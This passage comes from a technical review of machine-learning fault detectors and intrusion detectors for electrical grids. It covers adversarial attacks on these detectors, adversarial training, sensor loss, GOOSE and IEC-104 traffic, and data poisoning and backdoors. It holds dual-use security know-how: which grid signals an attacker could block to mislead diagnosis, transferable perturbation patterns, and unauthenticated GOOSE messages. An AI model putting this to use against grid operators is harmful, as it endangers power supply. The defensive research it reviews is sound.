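| Permitted false-trip rate | Trees: decisions missed | Trees: faults followed by a false trip | Network: decisions missed | Network: faults followed by a false trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.007% | 11.3% | 0.008% | 12.7% |
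| 0.01% | 0.195% | 1.6% | 0.039% | 2.1% |
| 0.001% | 1.575% | 0.2% | 3.128% | 0.3% |

The network missed far fewer faults than the other detector when the permitted false-alarm rate was 0.01 percent, but more when it was 0.001 percent. The second result is less certain because the stricter setting was chosen using data in which it produced three or fewer false alarms.

Even a very low rate of false trips may be too high for continuous use. The decision trees gave a false trip before the fault in 0.011 percent of the simulations, or about one in 9,000. Each simulation lasts one second, so if normal operation resembled the periods before the fault, a relay would give at least nine false trips a day. That figure is rough because it rests on so few cases. Waiting for several positive decisions in a row might reduce false trips, which Oelhaf and colleagues suggest but do not test.

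### Which signals matter most

A centralised model that collects measurements from many places can lose some of them when a sensor or communication link fails. Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization*, tested how such losses affect fault diagnosis. They simulated a grid's waveforms in fine time steps, then removed sensors, lowered the sampling rate or briefly interrupted communication.

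Classification held up well under most of these conditions, but losing one phase's signals lowered performance by about 13 percent. This makes sense because a fault between one phase and the ground changes mainly that phase's signals, so without them the model has little evidence of the fault.

Location was more sensitive. Losing the current signals raised the location error by over 150 percent, so an error of 4 kilometres, for example, would become more than 10. Currents are especially important for location, and having all three phases is for classification. A utility that can afford only a few backup sensors could use these results to decide where to put them, and an attacker able to block only a few signals could use them to choose which ones.

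Longer recordings may not make up for poor measurements. In *Controlled Comparison*, the best models' location error stayed at about 10 percent of line length whether they had 10 or 50 milliseconds of data. Accuracy also differed between parts of the grid, which suggests that the grid's layout limits accuracy more than recording length does.

### Attacks on fault prediction

Random failures don't show what a deliberate attack can do. *The Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) warns that false data could cause unwarranted trips or prevent necessary ones. False data could also send a repair crew to the wrong place. *Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids* (Ardito, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2022) studied attacks of that kind.

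They simulated 11 types of fault in four zones of a small distribution network and trained neural networks to predict the zone, the type or both. The attacker knew the networks and could change each input by a small fixed amount. The table compares the networks' accuracy at one attack strength with that of random guessing.

| Prediction | Guessing | No attack | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
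|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zone | 25% | 71% | 17% | 16% |
| Type | 9% | 46% | 9% | 5% |
| Zone and type | 2% | 45% | 10% | 3% |

The many-step attack made predictions of the fault's zone and type worse than guessing. Random noise did much less harm, as in earlier experiments on images. An attacker who could make the model predict a particular wrong zone could choose where a crew goes, but this was harder to do. The many-step version of this targeted attack left zone accuracy at about 27 percent.

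Even without an attack, these networks got the fault type wrong more than half the time. They also received only voltages, though locating a fault seems to depend heavily on currents. The attack altered 48 summary features calculated from the waveforms, such as averages and energies, and Ardito and colleagues did not check whether any real waveform could produce the altered values. The results show that this kind of model is easy to mislead if an attacker can change its inputs directly, but they are a poor guide to how a good fault locator would perform under attack.

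Ardito and colleagues did not try any defence, but they describe earlier work in which adversarial training helped a network that distinguishes faults from lines and capacitors being switched on, at least against the attacks tested.

### Attacks on power-quality recognition

The most detailed defence results come from power-quality recognition, a related task that classifies disturbances in a voltage or current waveform, such as brief dips, spikes and flicker. Faults cause some of these disturbances. *Is Machine Learning in Power Systems Vulnerable?* (2018) showed that small changes to the waveform could make a classifier label spikes and distorted signals as normal, although a technician would still have recognised the disturbances.

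Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition*, developed stronger attacks and tried adversarial training as a defense. Their network sorted artificial signals into 17 classes. One attack calculated the smallest change to each signal that would alter the class the network assigned, and another added the same pattern to every signal. They measured the size of these changes relative to the signal.

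| Attack | Average size of change | Signals misclassified | Time per signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step gradient attack | 77% | 88% | 12 ms |
| Smallest change for each signal | 0.5% | 98% | 220 ms |
| One pattern for all signals | 2.6% | 74% | Under 0.01 ms |

The network had learned to tolerate random noise of about 3 percent in its signals, and the smallest harmful changes were about one-sixth that size.

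An attacker who doesn't know the network could still use the fixed pattern. When Tian and colleagues designed patterns on substitute networks, 73 to 76 percent of the altered signals misled the original network. Changes calculated on the substitutes separately for each signal misled it only 3.5 to 5.3 percent of the time.

The fixed pattern also suits a relay's short deadline because an attacker can prepare it in advance. An attack that takes 220 milliseconds to calculate is too slow for a decision based on 20 milliseconds of data. Using the fixed pattern against a live relay would still be harder than in this experiment, because with a 20-millisecond window and a decision every 2.5 milliseconds, each false value stays in eight successive windows and the pattern would have to work in eight positions.

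To defend the network, Tian and colleagues calculated a set of attacked signals once, then trained the network further on a mixture of attacked and clean signals.

| Extra training | Accuracy on clean signals | Accuracy on attacked signals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% | 2.1% |
| 1 pass through the data | 91.1% | 90.1% |
| 10 passes through the data | 83.1% | 93.3% |

The defended network gains a lot of accuracy under attack but also loses a lot on clean signals. After ten passes, its average accuracy would be higher than the undefended network's only if more than about one signal in seven were attacked. One pass looks like the better choice because it lowers that threshold to about one in 13, but its results varied by 10 to 11 percentage points between runs.

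The defended network may also be much less robust than its 93 percent score implies. Tian and colleagues calculated the attacked test signals against the original network, so the score does not measure how well the defended network withstands attacks designed for it. The defended network did better on attacked signals than on clean ones, which suggests that it had learned to recognise traces of the attack. Which part of a signal is altered depends on the signal's true class, so the alteration could reveal that class.

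Another measurement supports this doubt. When Tian and colleagues attacked the network again after three passes of training, the smallest change that misled it had roughly tripled. Tripling 0.5 percent gives about 1.5 percent, which is still half the size of the noise already in the signals.

### Stronger tests since then

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have adversarially trained a fault-diagnosis model against these attacks and then run new attacks on the trained model. Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) measure how close each decision comes to the trip threshold, but they warn that this does not measure robustness to altered inputs.

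The closest recent work is on predicting whether a grid will remain stable. In *Towards Robust Stability Prediction in Smart Grids*, Efatinasab, Brighente and colleagues (2025) trained a network on stable examples, artificial examples that differ from them, and stable examples altered by a one-step attack. The network learned to label the artificial and altered examples "unstable". It predicted stability with up to 98.1 percent accuracy and labelled up to 98.9 percent of attacks as unstable, including some from methods it had not trained on. It ran in under 7 milliseconds on a cheap single-board computer.

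Those figures don't apply to fault detection, partly because the network receives 12 summary values, such as how quickly customers react to price changes, rather than waveforms. More importantly, labelling every altered input "unstable" helps only if false alarms do little harm. If a relay treated altered readings as a fault, an attacker could trip a healthy line by altering them. A relay would do better to report doubtful data separately and rely on a backup measurement.

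### Changes in generation, fault resistance and location

The growth of solar panels and batteries changes what a fault looks like. Conventional generators can feed a large current into a fault, but solar and battery inverters limit the current they supply. Suppose a source normally supplies 500 amperes and an overcurrent relay trips at 1,000. A conventional generator might supply 2,500 amperes during a fault, while an inverter limited to 1.2 times its normal current would supply only 600. The relay would miss the inverter's fault, and a model trained on conventional generators might mistake it for heavy demand.

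Low current affects some models more than others. In Oelhaf and colleagues' 2026 study, logistic regression missed 4.7 percent of decisions for the 20 percent of faults with the weakest current, and 1.1 percent for the 20 percent with the strongest. The decision trees showed no such trend. But inverter control also changes the grid's impedances during a fault, so a good result on weak currents is only partial evidence that a model will cope with inverters.

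Fault resistance, the resistance of whatever the current flows through at the fault, had a more consistent effect. All three learned detectors missed the most faults when it was highest. In the distance-relay example, adding 5 ohms of resistance to 8 ohms of line reactance gives an impedance of √(8² + 5²), or about 9.4 ohms. A simple calculation would then place the fault 23.6 kilometres away instead of 20. Practical distance relays reduce this error by separating resistance from reactance, but current from the line's other end can bring some of it back.

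The simulated faults have resistances of only up to 10 ohms in Oelhaf and colleagues' data and 2 ohms in Ardito and colleagues'. A fault through a tree or dry soil can have a much higher resistance, so these studies leave out some of the faults that are hardest to detect.

Even moving a model to another relay on the same grid can make it unreliable. In *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) trained a simple neural network at each of eight relays on a simulated 110-kilovolt grid and tested each network at all eight. Each network had to detect a fault anywhere on the grid from a single relay's measurements.

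| Measure | Same relay | Other relays |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.730 | 0.734 |
| False-alarm rate | 8.8% | 34.1% |
| Missed faults | 39.9% | 31.8% |

The F1 score does not show the change because the increase in false alarms offsets the drop in missed faults. In 1,000 test windows with the same share of faults as the data, false alarms would rise from 28 to 109 and missed faults would fall from 271 to 216. Models trained at the middle of the three buses had an average false-alarm rate of 67 percent at the other two.

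Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues caution that other types of network may lose less performance at a new relay. Their network received unscaled measurements and missed many faults even at the relay where it was trained. AUC, which doesn't depend on the alarm threshold, fell only from 0.79 to 0.75, so an unsuitable threshold may have caused some of the false alarms. Engineers could reset the threshold at a new relay using only recordings of normal operation. The study deliberately left the threshold unchanged, so it does not show how much this would help.

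### Other ways to prepare a model

Adding noise to the training data takes much less computation than adversarial training, and it works if the real errors resemble the added ones. Martinsen, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Vulnerability Measurement of Deep Learning Methods for Cyber Defense*, tested this on a simulated microgrid with three generators. Their networks used one second of generator speeds, ten readings per generator, to identify which of three connections had a fault. Waiting one second for data is too slow for a relay, but the test still allows a comparison of training methods.

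Networks trained on noisy data did best when the test data were slightly less noisy. For example, a network trained at a noise level of 0.04 had its lowest error at 0.03. Martinsen and colleagues therefore recommend training with a little more noise than engineers expect in use. They also found that changes computed from the network's gradient caused larger errors than random noise at the same level. However, they tested the noise-trained networks only on random noise, so their results support noise training for ordinary meter error but not for attacks.

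Sensor dropout removes randomly chosen signals during training so that a model learns to manage without them. It suits failed sensors and blocked messages better than added noise or adversarial training with small changes. Xu and Teng trained on blocked weather inputs for a similar purpose in load forecasting. For fault diagnosis, Oelhaf and colleagues' 2025 results suggest removing whole sets of currents and single phases, since losing either did clear harm. Dropout cannot recover information missing from the remaining signals, so duplicate current sensors may still help more.

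Domain adaptation uses data from a new grid or relay, often unlabelled, to adjust a model to it. *A Scoping Review* says it may help when conditions change. Many versions train the model to represent data from the new and old sites in similar ways internally. But Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues found that a larger difference between these representations did not mean more errors. For false alarms, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.38). The analysis covered only one training run per relay, but it casts doubt on whether making the representations more alike would by itself prevent false trips.

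These methods address different problems, and no study in this field appears to have compared all four on the same faults. For a relay, sensor dropout and moderate noise are the more sensible starting point, because sensor failures and meter errors occur on every grid. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean data in Tian and colleagues' experiment, and that loss would be hard to accept in a device that disconnects lines. The case for adversarial training is stronger where a central model receives data over a network that an attacker might enter.

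### The lack of field recordings

All the fault results above come from simulations. *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (2026) sets out what such studies should report, including their timing and validation. Clearer reporting makes results easier to compare, but the models still need to be tested on real recordings.

Martinsen and colleagues came closest to using field data in these experiments. They recorded the frequency at an ordinary wall outlet while switching a small air compressor on and off. Added noise hardly affected the networks' errors, perhaps because the recordings were already noisy. Detecting a compressor is much easier than detecting a grid fault, so the test is weak evidence about how the networks would perform in grid protection.

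Real recordings contain events that many simulations leave out. Switching a line or energising a transformer can produce waveforms that resemble a fault, and saturated equipment can distort the waveforms of a real one. Oelhaf and colleagues' 2026 data contain no fault-free examples of such events. Their decision trees use sudden changes and high-frequency energy as evidence of a fault, but switching can also produce both, so false trips could be more frequent on a real grid.

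Missing labels are another obstacle. *Fault Inception Detection in Real-World Disturbance Data for Power System Protection* (2026) explains that transmission companies have large collections of recordings but rarely label exactly when each fault began. Without that time, researchers cannot measure a detector's delay to the millisecond. The paper proposes a detector that needs no training and combines several electrical indicators with rules for rejecting events that are not faults. It could supply the missing times, although a model trained on them would also learn the detector's mistakes.

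## Does adversarial training improve intrusion detection on grid networks?

Substations and control centres exchange readings, alarms and switching commands as network messages. An intrusion detector watches this traffic for signs of a break-in or tampering with the grid. Two experiments on power-system data tested adversarial training on such detectors, and in both it restored part of the performance lost under attack. But both experiments altered tables of features rather than real messages, and one tested the retrained detectors only on the kind of attack used in their training.

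### Counters, headers and contents

Inside a substation, protection devices often communicate through GOOSE (Generic Object-Oriented Substation Event), a protocol in the IEC 61850 standard. They use it, for example, to report that a breaker has opened or to command one to open. These messages must arrive within about 4 milliseconds, so GOOSE skips the internet's addressing and delivery steps and runs directly on Ethernet. Moore (2026), in *Anomaly Detection in IEC-61850 GOOSE Networks*, points out that GOOSE has no built-in encryption or authentication, so any device on the same network can imitate another.

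Each GOOSE message carries two counters that help a detector. The status number rises by one when the reported state changes, and the sequence number rises by one with each repeat of the same state. After a change, the device repeats its message quickly at first and then at growing intervals. For example, if a breaker's messages carry status 7 and sequence numbers 40, 41 and 42, and the breaker then opens, the next messages should carry status 8 and sequence numbers 0, 1 and 2, in quick succession. An old message with status 6 would break this pattern, and a jump in the sequence number from 42 to 55 would suggest missing messages.

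IEC-104 traffic between substations and control centres is slower. Hoque and colleagues divided recorded IEC-104 traffic into 7,107 two-minute windows and gave their detector only header information. The table breaks down the recall ranges given earlier.

| Attack | Effect on the traffic | Attack windows | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report blocking | Reports stop arriving | 65 | 98% |
| Replay | Old messages appear again | 105 | 87% |
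| Man in the middle | Messages change on their way | 207 | 35% |
| Masquerade | Messages come from an impostor | 148 | 32% |
| Value change | Reported values are false | 112 | 11% |

The detector gave false alarms in 2.4 percent of normal windows, or about six in an eight-hour shift, which Hoque and colleagues consider too many for a real control room. They also checked whether command types could reveal the attacks. None of the five attacks introduced a command type absent from normal traffic, and only the man-in-the-middle attack made the mix of types noticeably more unusual.

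A simulation on a 14-bus grid shows which data each kind of attack affects. The figures are the share of attacks detected when about 6 percent of normal windows trigger false alarms.

| Detector's input | Attacks on the traffic's structure | Crude false values | Physically consistent false values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Residuals | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

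A detection rate of 6 percent is no better than chance in this test. Adding physical data to the network data exposes crude false values but not physically consistent ones, because of the information limit described earlier. The network features were simulated, so the test illustrates the IEC-104 result but does not independently confirm it.

### An early test with decision trees

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems* (Anthi, Williams and colleagues, 2020) uses data from a small test system with two generators and four relays, built by Mississippi State University and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The dataset has 78,377 records, 71 percent of them malicious. Of the 128 values in each record, 116 are electrical measurements and 12 come from device logs and network alerts, so the results apply more to falsified measurements than to network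 traffic.

The team tested J48, a single decision tree, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees. They altered the malicious records with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, which changes the few features that most affect a model's decision. They calculated the changes on a neural network and then tested them on the tree models, using many combinations of how many features to alter and by how much.

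| F1 score | Random forest | J48 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation, no attack | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Test records, no attack | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Test records, most damaging alterations | 0.51 | 0.46 |

The losses were therefore 16 and 20 percentage points. (The paper prints 0.57 as the forest's lowest score, but its own counts of right and wrong answers give 0.51, which fits the 16-point loss.)

A larger drop, from 0.93 in cross-validation to 0.67 on the test records, occurred before any attack. The team split the records at random, so the two scores should have been close. The gap suggests that something else differed between the two sets of records, perhaps how their values were rescaled. On the unaltered test records, the forest raised false alarms for 68 percent of the benign cases and J48 for 59 percent, which is too many for a control room to use either detector, even without an attacker.

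Anthi and colleagues tested adversarial training by taking the most damaging set of altered records for each classifier and moving a random 20 percent of it into the training data. The random forest then scored 0.76 and J48 scored 0.80, which the paper describes as gains of 2 and 11 points. The baselines for those gains, 0.74 and 0.69, came from alterations that had made the attacks easier to detect than the originals. The paper shows the retrained classifiers' scores under the most damaging alterations only in charts. The forest improved for every combination tried, while J48 improved significantly for only about 30 percent of them.

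The retrained classifiers recovered against the same kind of attack that was in their training data. The altered records left for testing came from the same method, neural network and original attacks as those used in training, so differently altered copies of one record could be in both sets. The team did not calculate new alterations to beat the retrained trees. If the test records differed from the original training records in some accidental way, adding any of them to the training data might have helped, altered or not. Training a second pair of classifiers with the same number of unaltered test records added would have shown how much of the gain came from the alterations. Anthi and colleagues warn that adversarial training may not always be enough, because it is hard to anticipate every attack.

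### Network and physical data together

Hoque and colleagues went further by letting the attacker query the detector. Their random forest uses both network traffic and electrical measurements to classify half-second windows as normal operation or one of five attacks: false data injection, password guessing, ransomware, a backdoor, and a reverse shell (a connection through which an intruder controls a machine). With shuffled data, it had a macro-F1 of 0.96, compared with 0.85 using only network features and 0.77 using only physical features.

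With the data kept in time order, the score fell further when the test separated past from future more strictly. Macro-F1 was 0.93 when blocks of neighbouring windows stayed together, 0.88 ± 0.06 over eight tests on later windows, and 0.80 when the forest trained on the first three-quarters of each recording and was tested on the rest. The four other types of model tested also did worse in time order. A neural network that received the four previous windows as well as the current one had the highest score on shuffled data (0.99) and the largest fall (to 0.87), probably because the extra context makes it easier to recognise a near-copy of a training example.

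Even 0.88 may be too high. The dataset has only 1,529 windows, less than 13 minutes of data, and each class comes from a separate recording. If someone had copied a large file during the ransomware recording, the forest could have learned to identify ransomware by the file transfer. It relied most on the number of packets and their total length, which depend on whatever else the network was doing. Testing in time order doesn't remove this problem, because the earlier and later windows of a class still come from the same recording. Hoque and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper bound.

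The attacks in the next table changed each feature by up to one-tenth of its standard deviation. The macro-F1 figures start from the shuffled score of 0.96, so they leave out the loss from changes over time.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Gradient attack built on a substitute network | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Adaptive attack on physical features | 0.67 | 0.82 |
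| Adaptive attack on physical and network features | 0.34 | 0.55 |

Adversarial training recovered about half of the score lost to the first adaptive attack and a third of the score lost to the second. A score of 0.55 over six classes is still poor. The gradient attack did no more harm than random search, because a forest has no gradient and attack directions calculated on a neural network transfer poorly to it. A team that ran only those two attacks would have concluded that the undefended forest's score never falls below 0.79.

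The adaptive attacker probes the detector in use and adjusts its changes in response. Hoque and colleagues do not make clear whether this attacker probed the forest again after retraining. If the altered windows were calculated against the original forest, the figures of 0.82 and 0.55 are too optimistic.

Randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority answer, did about as well as adversarial training. It raised macro-F1 under the first adaptive attack from 0.67 to 0.80. Hoque and colleagues write that its false-alarm rate "rises to 9.1%", but their results for individual classes show that the undefended forest also misclassified about 9 percent of normal windows, so smoothing may have added fewer false alarms than they suggest. At two windows a second, the forest would still give about 11 false alarms a minute with or without smoothing.

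Another option is to have the detector leave a window unclassified when its confidence is low. Setting aside the 20 percent of windows with the lowest confidence removed 88 percent of the forest's errors, again with shuffled data. On a live network that would be about 35,000 windows a day, too many for a person to check, so a slower program would have to do it. In the IEC-104 data, the forest also had low confidence on most of the falsified values it missed, which suggests using low confidence as the signal to check the physical measurements.

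### Altered features that no traffic could produce

Hoque and colleagues say their feature attacks are infeasible on a real grid. In their tests, the attacker edits the features that the detector has calculated from network traffic. A real attacker can only send, block or change messages, from which the detector then calculates the features.

The difference matters because the features depend on one another. Suppose a window contains 100 packets with an average length of 80 bytes and a total length of 8,000. An attack on the feature table might change these values to 103, 78 and 8,300. No set of packets can produce that row, because 103 packets averaging 78 bytes have a total length of 8,034. An attack on the table could also give a window 103.4 packets, or reduce the packet count of a password-guessing attack even though sending fewer packets would mean making fewer guesses.

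Measurements differ a little because an intruder who controls a message can write any numbers into it. Anthi and colleagues' records include the voltage on each phase and the zero-sequence voltage, which is a third of the vector sum of the three phase voltages. In a balanced system with 100 volts on each phase, that sum is zero. If phase A alone rises to 130 volts, the sum is 30 volts and the zero-sequence voltage should be 10 volts. An intruder could raise the phase A value and leave the zero-sequence value at zero, but a simple calculation would expose the change.

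Testing with impossible rows can make a detector look more fragile than it is. The limit on each feature also rules out large, realistic changes, as it does for meter readings. An intruder who floods a network may change the packet count by many standard deviations, far more than the limit of one-tenth of a standard deviation. Hoque and colleagues regard their feature attacks as an upper bound on the harm that any attack within the same limits could do, but their searches may have missed worse attacks.

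The detector still performed poorly when the attacker was restricted to realistic changes. On the simulated 14-bus grid, Hoque and colleagues searched only among false readings that obey the linear power-flow equations, and macro-F1 fell from 0.97 to 0.33. In a harder test, with no meters on some lines, the detector caught 26 percent of the false data. Adversarial training on the same kind of physically consistent changes raised this to 53 percent but lowered macro-F1 on clean data from 0.89 to 0.84. They report that this worked materially better than adversarial training without the physical constraint.

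That test concerns measurements. In a comparable test for traffic, researchers would change the attacking program, send its packets over a test network and let the detector calculate the features as usual. Neither Hoque and colleagues nor Anthi and colleagues did this, so it is still unknown how much adversarial training helps against traffic that an intruder could really send.

### Surges in household demand

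An intrusion may also show up in household electricity use. Someone who takes over many air conditioners, water heaters or car chargers can switch them on together and strain the grid. Madabhushi and Dewri, in *Mitigating Over-Generalization in Anomalous Power Consumption Detection using Adversarial Training*, study detectors for such surges. A neural network predicts a household's next reading from the previous 60, and the detector raises an alarm if the error is large compared with the average error so far.

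The network's predictions can adjust to an attack's false data. Suppose a home that normally uses 1 kilowatt suddenly uses 50. The error in the first minute is 49 kilowatts, but the false level then becomes part of the network's input. If the network predicts 50 for the next minute, the error disappears while the surge continues. Madabhushi and Dewri also saw predictions of more than 100 kilowatts after a surge, which led to false alarms.

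One-step and many-step adversarial training were used to make the networks follow unusually high inputs less closely. This improved the simplest network's detection performance by 70 percent, making it comparable to the most complex of the three. However, some networks got worse, and some attacks still went undetected. The attacks in these tests are surges that an intruder could cause without knowing the model, which makes them more realistic than changes to a feature table. As with load forecasters, the likely drawback is a slower response to real changes, such as a family's new car charger.

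The alarm thresholds are a further weakness. Madabhushi and Dewri set them at the 80th percentile of validation scores for two of the networks and at the 70th for the third, so 20 or 30 percent of those validation readings would raise an alarm. With one reading a minute, that is 288 or 432 alarms per household per day. At such rates, only a pattern across many homes could be worth an operator's attention.

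### A warning from a water plant

Attack records are scarce in every industry, which makes adversarial examples an attractive substitute. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, tried this substitution at a water treatment test plant. The approach went wrong in a way that could easily recur on a grid.

Three tree-based classifiers were trained on normal records and 112,480 adversarial records made with the saliency-map method that Anthi and colleagues used. They were then tested on 449,919 records from a period with 36 real attacks. The best classifier reached 95 percent accuracy with no false alarms, but it labelled about 37 percent of the attack records normal. The random forest labelled every record normal and scored 88 percent accuracy because 88 percent of the test records were normal.

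Mustafa and colleagues describe the test attacks as unseen in training. That is true of the original records, but the adversarial examples were altered versions of records from the same dataset, so the classifiers had been indirectly exposed to the attacks. The forest still missed all of them, apparently because it had learned to recognise traces of the alteration method, which real attacks lack.

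### Moving a detector to another substation

Substations differ in their equipment, layout and message timing. Moore trained five detectors on simulated GOOSE traffic and tested them, without retraining, on data from a second test system with different devices. He did not use adversarial training. One detector was a random forest that learned from labelled attacks, and the other four were autoencoders trained only on normal traffic. Three of the autoencoders were recurrent and read several messages at a time.

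| Detector | Messages read at once | F1, first system | F1, second system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| Autoencoder (not recurrent) | 1 | 0.58 | 0.14 |
| GRU (recurrent) | 5 | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 10 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| Simple recurrent network | 10 | 0.86 | 0.26 |

Moore concludes that learning from sequences of messages transfers better than learning from labelled attacks, but the scores could also come from a detector that flags everything. Such a detector has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of attacks, p, so its F1 score is 2p / (1 + p). That gives 0.14 if 7.6 percent of the messages are attacks. Moore counts a group of messages as an attack if any message in it is one, so longer groups count as attacks more often. Shares of 11 percent for groups of five and 15 percent for groups of ten would give the other two scores.

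The two detectors that read one message also had the same score to four decimal places, as did the two that read ten. All five detectors may have flagged everything on the second system. This is a guess, because the results table gives no precision or recall for this test. But the recurrent networks' advantage is weak evidence until someone rules this explanation out.

Missing data may have contributed, because the second dataset lacked 8 of the 21 features that the forest and the LSTM used, and Moore filled the gaps with zeros. He expects that resetting the alarm thresholds with a sample of normal traffic from the new site would recover much of the loss. This remedy is more promising than adversarial training, which uses small, harmful changes that bear little resemblance to the differences between substations.

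Speed also affects the choice of detector. The forest took 21.8 milliseconds per message, while the other detectors took less than 2. But Hoque and colleagues' forest, with six times as many trees, took 0.3 milliseconds per window, so the software matters more than the type of model. The 4-millisecond limit applies only to detectors that hold messages back while checking them, so a detector that examines a copy of the traffic can take longer.

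Another GOOSE study had more success in moving between sites. Lozano-Paredes, Bote-Curiel and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection in IEC 61850 GOOSE Networks*, trained two autoencoders on normal traffic from a working high-voltage substation in Spain and tested them on public recordings from a laboratory with 18 devices. One reads features of the counters, such as jumps in the sequence number, and the other reads features of the timing. The system raises an alarm if either finds something unusual. The table combines their results for suppressed messages, altered data and flooding.

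| Window length | Counters: attack windows detected | Counters: false alarms | Timing: attack windows detected | Timing: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 59 of 59 | 208 | 54 of 59 | 946 |
| 0.5 s | 62 of 66 | 11 | 59 of 66 | 2,031 |
| 1 s | 37 of 44 | 3 | 38 of 44 | 1,704 |
| 3 s | 22 of 26 | 3 | 22 of 26 | 681 |

Among the single models, only the counter model with the shortest window reaches the detection rates "above 99%" claimed in the abstract. Most of the attack windows are floods, which are easy to notice, but with half-second windows the counter model missed 4 of the 11 windows with altered data. The false-alarm rates are below 1% because the recordings contain so many normal windows, yet the timing model still produced far more false alarms than correct detections. Monitoring only the counters, in half-second windows, looks like the better choice for a control room.

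The counters follow rules that the standard sets for every substation, which may explain why this model transferred well. But Moore's detectors also took changes in the counters as input and did badly, so the rules can't fully explain it. The Spanish recordings contain no faults or switching. A real fault sets off a burst of messages with new status numbers, and the published results for the three attacks do not show how often such a burst would raise a false alarm. An intruder who kept the counters consistent might also escape detection.

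### One detector across several sites

Utilities may not want to send all their raw data to one place. In *Performance Evaluation of Vertical Federated Machine Learning Against Adversarial Threats*, Tucker, Hossain and Singh (2024) of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) examine an attack detector divided among three areas of a simulated 13-bus grid. A small neural network in each area reduces local data to a few numbers, which another neural network at the control centre combines to detect attacks.

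This arrangement gives intruders a new target: the numbers sent between sites. Tucker and colleagues blocked those numbers, replayed old ones or replaced them with the largest values seen earlier. The harm depended on the attack, what the detector had to classify, and whether the control centre averaged the areas' numbers or took their maximum. The attacks also slowed each prediction.

An invented example shows why it matters how the areas' scores are combined. Suppose three areas send scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, where higher scores indicate an attack. The average is 0.47 and the maximum is 0.9. If an intruder replaces the 0.9 with an old value of 0.1, the average falls to 0.2 and the maximum to 0.3, so either method may miss the attack. If the intruder can only reach the first area and lowers its score to zero, the average falls to 0.4 but the maximum stays at 0.9. However, using the maximum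 means that one false 0.9 is enough to set off an alarm when there is no attack.

Tucker and colleagues tested how the attacks affect a trained detector but did not test adversarial training as a defense. Training on altered meter readings would not prepare the central network for false numbers from a local one, so the perturbation set used in training would have to include those numbers too. Authenticating and time-stamping the messages between sites would stop most replacements and replays without changing the detector's accuracy on clean data.

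## What if the training data have already been tampered with?

The training methods described so far all use an archive of past data and assume that it is correct. Adversarial training searches for harmful changes to the recorded inputs and adjusts the model's weights to fit the recorded answers. If those answers are false, the training makes the model's errors harder to correct.

Suppose an attack on the three-bus triangle once made demand at bus 2 read as 50 megawatts instead of 20. Nobody noticed, so the record is labelled genuine in the archive. Ordinary training teaches a detector to accept that reading, and adversarial training with a limit of 5 megawatts teaches it to accept everything from 45 to 55. If staff caught a later attack at 53 megawatts and labelled it false, the same training would require an alarm for everything from 48 to 58. No detector can both accept readings between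 48 and 55 and raise an alarm for them. Li and colleagues' version of adversarial training avoids this conflict because it alters only records labelled false, but it never prepares the detector for variants of the missed attack.

If someone has lowered every demand figure in a forecaster's training data by 5 percent, adversarial training produces forecasts that resist small input changes but are about 5 percent too low.

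### Three kinds of contamination

- **Mislabelled samples** have the wrong answer attached. A missed attack filed as normal operation is one example, and a fault logged against the wrong line is another. This can happen without anyone intending it.
- **Gradual contamination** adds false values in steps small enough to pass every check, like the daily 4 percent reductions that misled the self-updating forecaster.
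- **A backdoor** is a hidden pattern in some of the training records that teaches the model to make a chosen error whenever the pattern appears. The model behaves normally the rest of the time.

Mislabelling and gradual contamination usually raise the error on ordinary inputs, so testing the model on trustworthy data can reveal them. A backdoor may leave that error almost unchanged, so *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), a study of image classifiers, measures how often backdoors succeed as well as accuracy on clean data. A utility can't measure that success rate without knowing the pattern that triggers the backdoor.

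### A detector trained on unnoticed attacks

In *Robust Graph Autoencoder-Based Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Against Data Poisoning*, Takiddin, Ismail and colleagues (2023) simulated the mislabelling problem on grids of 14, 39 and 118 buses. They generated six kinds of false data, including small random changes and replays of old readings, and added them to the training data labelled as "benign". Their detector is a graph autoencoder with a memory for earlier readings, similar to the one in their later study of evasive attacks.

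The table gives the percentage of attacks detected on the 118-bus grid. Each detector was trained on seven layouts of the grid and tested on two others. The column headings show what share of the "benign" training records were actually attacks.

| Detector | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | False alarms, 0% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network | 74.6 | 71.0 | 66.0 | 59.7 | 26.3 to 41.2 |
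| Autoencoder without the grid's layout | 87.9 | 85.9 | 82.6 | 78.0 | 10.1 to 19.5 |
| Graph network | 96.1 | 94.3 | 91.3 | 87.2 | 2.6 to 11.1 |
| Graph autoencoder | 99.1 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 0.3 to 2.2 |

At the highest level, the graph autoencoder lost 1.6 percentage points and the graph network lost 8.9. But the share of attacks the autoencoder missed still rose from 0.9 to 2.5 percent, and its false alarms increased sevenfold.

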